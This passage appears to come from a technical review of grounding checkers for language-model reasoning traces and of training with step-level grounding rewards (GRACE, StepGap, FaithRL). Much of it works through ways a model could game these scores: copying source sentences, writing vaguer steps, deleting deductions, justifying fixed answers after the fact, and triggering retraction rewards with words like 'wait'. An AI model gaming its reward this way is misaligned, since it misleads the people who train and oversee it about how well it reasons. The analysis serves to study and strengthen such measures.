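| NLI on the whole evidence | Good for factual steps in REVEAL, near chance on StepGap's steps | $0.57 for an 11-billion-parameter model | Yes | No |
| MiniCheck | Much the same as NLI on the whole evidence | $0.02 | Yes | No |
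| Language-model judge | F1 of 77 to 81 on GRACE for the best models | $8.23 for GPT-4 in 2024 | Not fully | Yes, if asked |
| StepGap | F1 of 72.0 on its own test | $0.30 | NLI stages only | Yes, if it finds a quote |
| VeriCoT | No test against step labels | Several language-model calls per step | Solver only | Yes, as a list of premises |

MiniCheck was 400 times cheaper than GPT-4, but some language models now cost much less. StepGap uses GPT-4.1-mini and costs about 30 cents per 1,000 steps, about 16 times as much per check as MiniCheck. The difference is negligible for a single trace, but checking GRACE's full pool of 640,000 steps would cost about $190 with StepGap and $12 with MiniCheck at these rates.

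An NLI model with fixed weights always gives the same probabilities for the same pair of texts. This makes it easier to compare scores from different months or trace a wrong verdict to its cause. A language model's verdict can change between runs, and Pham and colleagues' results show how much the prompt can affect it. StepGap is only partly repeatable because it uses a language model to select the quote for its NLI model.

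Similarity followed by NLI always shows which sentence it used, an advantage that accuracy scores don't measure. If the program paired a step about the bridge with a sentence about the tunnel, a reader would quickly notice. MiniCheck returns only a score for the whole document, which Tang and colleagues list as a limitation. A user could split the claim to find the unsupported part, but would still have to search the document for the evidence.

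A language-model judge can quote its evidence, but it may invent the quotation. To catch this, *VERDI* (2026) searches the source for each quotation and requires at least 80% of the words to match. That would catch a wholly invented quotation, but a ten-word quotation with one wrong date would still pass, because 90% of its words match. A program that checks quotations against a source should therefore require an exact match.

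A judge can score an answer poorly even when the answer includes a real quotation from its source. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a test of German question answering in which a judge gave one such answer the lowest score, 1, although it was correct. A human reviewer gave it a 4.

For most uses, a strong language-model judge is the best-supported choice for accuracy, since the leading ones did well on difficult steps in GRACE and GPT-4o-mini raised far fewer false alarms than similarity-based scores in Sinha's tests. Similarity followed by NLI is easier to justify when the steps are mostly plain factual claims, when the documents can't leave a local machine or when scores have to stay comparable over time. A program could also run similarity and NLI on every step and send only the steps labeled neutral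 to a judge. This would save money, but the judge would never check steps that the NLI model wrongly accepted.

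## What does a high grounding score leave open?

Even a perfectly accurate checker would measure only whether the documents support the steps in a trace. A model can raise its grounding score without reasoning better, for example by copying sentences from the source or avoiding specifics. It may also have settled on its answer before writing any steps. These problems matter more when developers use the score as a training reward, because training then reinforces whatever raises it.

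### Copying

In the bridge example, the four steps had a mean score of 0.516, and one of them gave a false date, 1978. If the model adds four sentences copied from the evidence, each scoring 0.990, the total rises from 2.065 to 6.025 and the mean rises to 6.025/8 = 0.753, but the false date is still there. If one of the copies were the sentence with the right date, 1987, the trace would contradict itself and still score 0.753.

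Copying raises the mean even more if the score counts only entailment, from 0.288 to 0.634. Using the lowest step score instead of the mean removes the incentive to copy, because the lowest score stays at 0.035 however many copies the model adds.

MarODE penalises repetition in its quality component rather than in its grounding score. For each pair of steps, the program counts the words that appear in only one of the two. If there are d such words, the penalty is e^(−d/4), so identical steps get 1 and steps that differ by ten words get 0.08. One minus the average penalty makes up half of the quality score, or a sixth of the final score.

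Suppose all four added steps repeat "The bridge opened in 1932", which is already in the trace. Then 10 of the 28 pairs of steps are identical. The repetition measure falls from 0.93 to 0.59, which lowers the final score by 0.057, but the better evidence score raises it by 0.079. Ignoring the other parts of the score, the net gain is about 0.022. Copying four different sentences from a longer document would raise the score more.

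A model can also raise its score by deleting reasoning. With the date corrected, the bridge trace scores 0.755. If the model removes the trace's two deductions, only two copied sentences remain, and the mean score rises to 0.990.

### Vague steps

A model can avoid contradicting the source by leaving out detail. If it replaces the false date with "at some point", the step becomes "The council closed the bridge to lorries at some point after an inspection." The evidence entails this, so the step's score rises from 0.035 to about 0.990 and the mean rises to 0.755, the same as if the model had corrected the date. But a reader can no longer work out how long lorries used the bridge.

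Being vague raises the expected score even when the model is fairly confident. If it is 90% sure of the date, stating the date gives an expected score of 0.9 × 0.990 + 0.1 × 0.035 = 0.89, compared with 0.99 for leaving it out.

### Evidence that the trace ignores

MarODE looks for evidence for each step, but doesn't check whether the steps use the important evidence. Suppose the source also contains the sentence "The council lifted the ban in 1995", and the question is whether lorries can use the bridge today. A trace could copy the sentences about the closure and about Varga, then answer "no". Both steps would score 0.990, and MarODE doesn't score the answer.

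Labels on individual steps have the same limit, even when people write them. GRACE has an error type called evidence neglect, but it applies to a step that wrongly describes information as missing or loses track of a change. If the model skips the sentence about 1995, there is no step to label for that omission.

ROSCOE's Informativeness-Step partly addresses omitted evidence by matching source sentences to steps, but a source sentence can be similar to a step that doesn't use it. For example, a sentence about lifting a ban might have a cosine similarity of 0.70 with a step about imposing it. ROSCOE rescales this to 0.85, so leaving out the lifting of the ban would barely lower the score. The measure also penalises traces for leaving out irrelevant passages, and many of the passages in GRACE's document questions are distractors.

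A list of the facts needed for each question allows a more direct test of whether a trace uses them all. *FaithRL* uses such lists for MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that each require several facts. Before training, the language model Qwen2.5-7B used all the needed facts in 26% of 39,876 traces, and 73% of those traces had the right answer. In 36% of traces, every step passed the grounding check, but about one in ten of these still gave a wrong answer.

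### False and misleading sources

A grounding check does not test whether the documents are correct. If one document dates the bridge's opening to 1932 and another to 1935, a step copied from either scores 0.990. A program that keeps only the best match would not reveal the conflict.

A source can also mislead without containing an error. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a model was asked whether the physicist Heinrich Gerhard Kuhn and the actress Elfie Pertramer came from the same country. The evidence described Kuhn as a British physicist, and StepGap passed the step that repeated this. The model concluded that they came from different countries, but both came from Germany. StepGap did flag the conclusion, because the evidence didn't establish where Kuhn came from.

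### Reasons written after the answer

A model can write a grounded trace to justify an answer that was already fixed. The traces used to test MarODE are a clear case, because Nandi and colleagues supplied the verdict in advance. Such a trace can still get a high evidence score, because the score depends only on how the steps compare with the source.

Even when a model finds its own answer, a high grounding score doesn't show whether the written steps led to that answer or were added afterward to justify it, because a grounding check doesn't change a step and rerun the model to see whether the answer changes.

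Grounding and process faithfulness can even conflict. In one GRACE trace, the question involved the principle that it is fraud to sell an item you know to be defective while calling it sound. A seller named Wilton had described a bicycle as in good condition while knowing very little about it. In its first step, the model classified this as fraud. In its second step, it identified that Wilton hadn't known of the defect, and it chose the right answer.

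Pham and colleagues report that the annotators marked the first step ungrounded and the second grounded, so half of these steps are grounded. Deleting the first step would raise the share to 100% but hide the mistake and the correction. If the original trace accurately recorded the model's reasoning, the edited trace would be a worse record despite its higher score.

### Rewarding grounded steps in GRACE

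GRACE, StepGap and FaithRL all include experiments that use step checks in training, with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes several traces for the same question, and a program gives each a reward. Training then makes traces with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

Pham and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3 at each of three sizes. One version received a reward only for its answer, measured by word overlap (F1) with the reference answer. The other received that reward plus the share of its reasoning steps that a separate checker accepted. Both lost a point for a badly formatted response.

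Suppose two four-step traces reach the right answer, but all four steps are grounded in the first and only two in the second. Rewarding the answer alone gives each trace 1. The combined reward gives them 2.0 and 1.5, so training favours the first. But adding four copied sentences to the second trace would raise its reward to 1.75, because six of its eight steps would then pass.

The table shows the percentage of grounded steps, as estimated by two language-model judges, one from the Qwen family and one from the Gemma family.

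| Model size | Training | Answer F1, logic | Answer F1, documents | Grounded (Qwen) | Grounded (Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | None | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| | Answers only | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| | Answers and steps | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| 4 billion | None | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| | Answers only | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| | Answers and steps | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
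| 8 billion | None | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| | Answers only | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| | Answers and steps | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

Rewarding answers alone made the smallest model much better at document questions, but its steps became less grounded. The same happened to a lesser degree with the largest model, but not with the middle one. Adding the step reward raised grounding, as scored by the Qwen judge, by 11 points in the smallest model but by only 1 and 3 points in the others. Pham and colleagues give no margins of error, so the smallest gains could be due to chance. The step reward also improved answers at every model size, by 0.4 to 3.3 points over rewarding answers alone.

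### StepGap's rewards for repair

Ji and colleagues give one point for a correct answer and smaller rewards or penalties for each step. A step without a gap adds 0.20, a missing link subtracts 0.05, and irrelevant evidence subtracts 0.10. The next step can add 0.10 for a new search or 0.15 for retracting a contradicted claim, but it subtracts 0.15 if it does not address the problem.

A contradicted claim earns 0.05 instead of losing points. Ji and colleagues worried that a penalty would teach the model to hide contradictions behind vaguer claims, which an NLI model is less likely to reject. But a model that makes a false claim and then retracts it in a sound step earns 0.40, the same as for two sound steps: 0.05 for the claim, 0.20 for the sound step and 0.15 for the retraction. The program detects retractions partly from words such as "actually" and "wait", and Ji and colleagues acknowledge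 that a model could exploit this. They saw no sign of it in training runs of 200 iterations, but the main runs lasted 3,000.

The step rewards are summed, so five steps without a gap add as much to the total as a correct answer. In training, each step's reward applies only to the words of that step, which may weaken the incentive to add more steps. A step too vague to match a quote could still earn 0.20, because StepGap passes intermediate steps that have no quote.

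This table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over three training runs. The yes/no check gives 0.20 for a step without a gap and 0 otherwise.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 32.1 | 28.1 |
| Answers and a yes/no step check | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| Answers and rewards by type of gap | 34.2 | 28.3 |
| The same, plus rewards for repair | 35.4 | 25.4 |

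The full reward raised Qwen's score by 3.3 points but lowered Llama's by 2.7. Ji and colleagues suggest that the reward sizes, which they tuned on Qwen, don't suit Llama. They also report a 5.6-point gain for Qwen, but the baseline for that figure is a single run that scored 29.8. The 3.3-point gain is more reliable because it comes from a three-run comparison. That comparison also shows the yes/no check slightly lowering Qwen's accuracy, although they describe the four rewards as steadily improving it.

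### FaithRL's selective credit

*FaithRL*, released in February 2026, bases a trace's reward on its answer and uses the step check to decide which steps that reward affects. If a trace does better than average, training reinforces only its supported steps. If it does worse, training discourages only its unsupported steps. Training therefore doesn't reinforce unsupported steps that come before a lucky guess, or discourage supported steps that come before a mistake.

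Adding copied sentences to a trace can't raise its overall reward. But when the trace succeeds, training still reinforces copied sentences that state needed facts, and gives no credit to a sound deduction that the checker rejects.

The reward for a correct answer is the model's rate of wrong answers before training, and the penalty for a wrong answer is its rate of correct answers before training. On MuSiQue, Qwen2.5-7B started with 59.2% correct and 16.3% wrong, which would make the rewards +0.163 for a correct answer and −0.592 for a wrong one. If the documents contain the answer, "I don't know" gets a reward of zero, so guessing has a higher expected reward only when the model's chance of being right is above 0.592/(0.592 + 0.163), or 78%. If the documents don't contain the answer, "I don't know" counts as correct.

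Compared with rewarding answers alone, FaithRL reduced wrong answers from 16.1% to 9.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 14.4% to 7.3% for Qwen, averaged over three datasets. Correct responses rose from 80.7% to 84.3% for Llama and slipped from 82.8% to 82.4% for Qwen. Separating the questions by whether the documents contain the answer gives a less favourable picture:

| Model and dataset | Answerable, answers only | Answerable, FaithRL | Unanswerable, answers only | Unanswerable, FaithRL |
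|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 83.5% | 81.7% | 88.8% | 93.3% |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 88.1% | 83.9% | 64.1% | 87.0% |
| Llama, MuSiQue | 68.9% | 65.3% | 90.5% | 94.7% |
| Qwen, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 82.0% | 78.0% | 87.9% | 92.7% |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 86.8% | 79.8% | 81.6% | 92.4% |
| Qwen, MuSiQue | 65.9% | 54.2% | 92.9% | 97.2% |

In all six cases, the model got fewer answerable questions right but was better at recognising unanswerable ones. Much of the improvement therefore came from caution, which is valuable where a wrong answer is harmful. The step check didn't produce the improvement alone, since adding it to ordinary answer rewards lowered Qwen's correct responses from 82.8% to 77.8%.

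The share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during Qwen's training, while rewarding answers alone produced no clear improvement. But the share of traces in which every step passed fell from 36% to 26% in a separate test on 39,876 MuSiQue traces. The results may differ because one measurement compares steps with the needed facts and the other compares them with the supplied context. Both results could also be correct if training left fewer unsupported steps but distributed them across more traces. For example, if every trace had five steps and one was unsupported, 80% of steps would pass, but no trace would pass in full.

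### Who measured the gains

The gains in accuracy are the most trustworthy, because all three studies compare answers with reference answers. GRACE and StepGap do this by matching words, while FaithRL uses a language model for the comparison. None of the gains in grounding comes from a fully independent judge:

- **GRACE:** The Qwen judge and a Gemma model had helped label the data used to train the reward checker. If the checker learned their mistakes, a model trained to satisfy it could fool the judges too.
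- **StepGap:** With the full reward, retrieved quotes supported 71.5% of the claims in answers. An NLI model made this judgement, as it does in the reward, and Ji and colleagues had tuned the reward sizes to raise this measure. They give the baseline as 0%, which is hard to believe for a model that answers about a third of questions correctly after searching.
- **FaithRL:** Llama-3.3-70B checked the steps during training, and the paper names no other judge for the rise to 82.5%.

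None of the three studies appears to have had people rate the trained models' traces, or to have measured how much text the models copied or how specific their steps were. In StepGap, which comes closest to testing for vagueness, Ji and colleagues penalised contradictions in a run of 200 iterations, and the rate of contradictions fell steadily. They report that the model did this by making vaguer, less supported claims, but they give no measure of vagueness.

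FaithRL's checker prompt rejects steps that lack specific details, add nothing new or merely state a plan. This safeguard is only partial because the checker is given just the needed facts and the current step, so it can't detect when a step repeats an earlier one.

There is also some evidence against padding. On GSM8K's maths problems, the model trained with FaithRL wrote 3.7 steps per problem, compared with 4.3 for the model trained on answers alone. On MATH500, a harder set, the figures were 4.2 and 6.4. However, these problems have no source documents to copy from.

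In both of the paper's example traces on document questions, the model trained with FaithRL quotes long passages, one of them twice. Two examples are too few to show whether training caused this copying.

One of these traces also contains a doubtful deduction. The question is which song on Coolio's greatest hits album samples Stevie Wonder. The source lists *Gangsta's Paradise* among the earlier albums that supplied songs for the compilation. The model infers that the compilation must include that album's title track, which the source doesn't state. The answer is correct, and the paper counts every step as valid.
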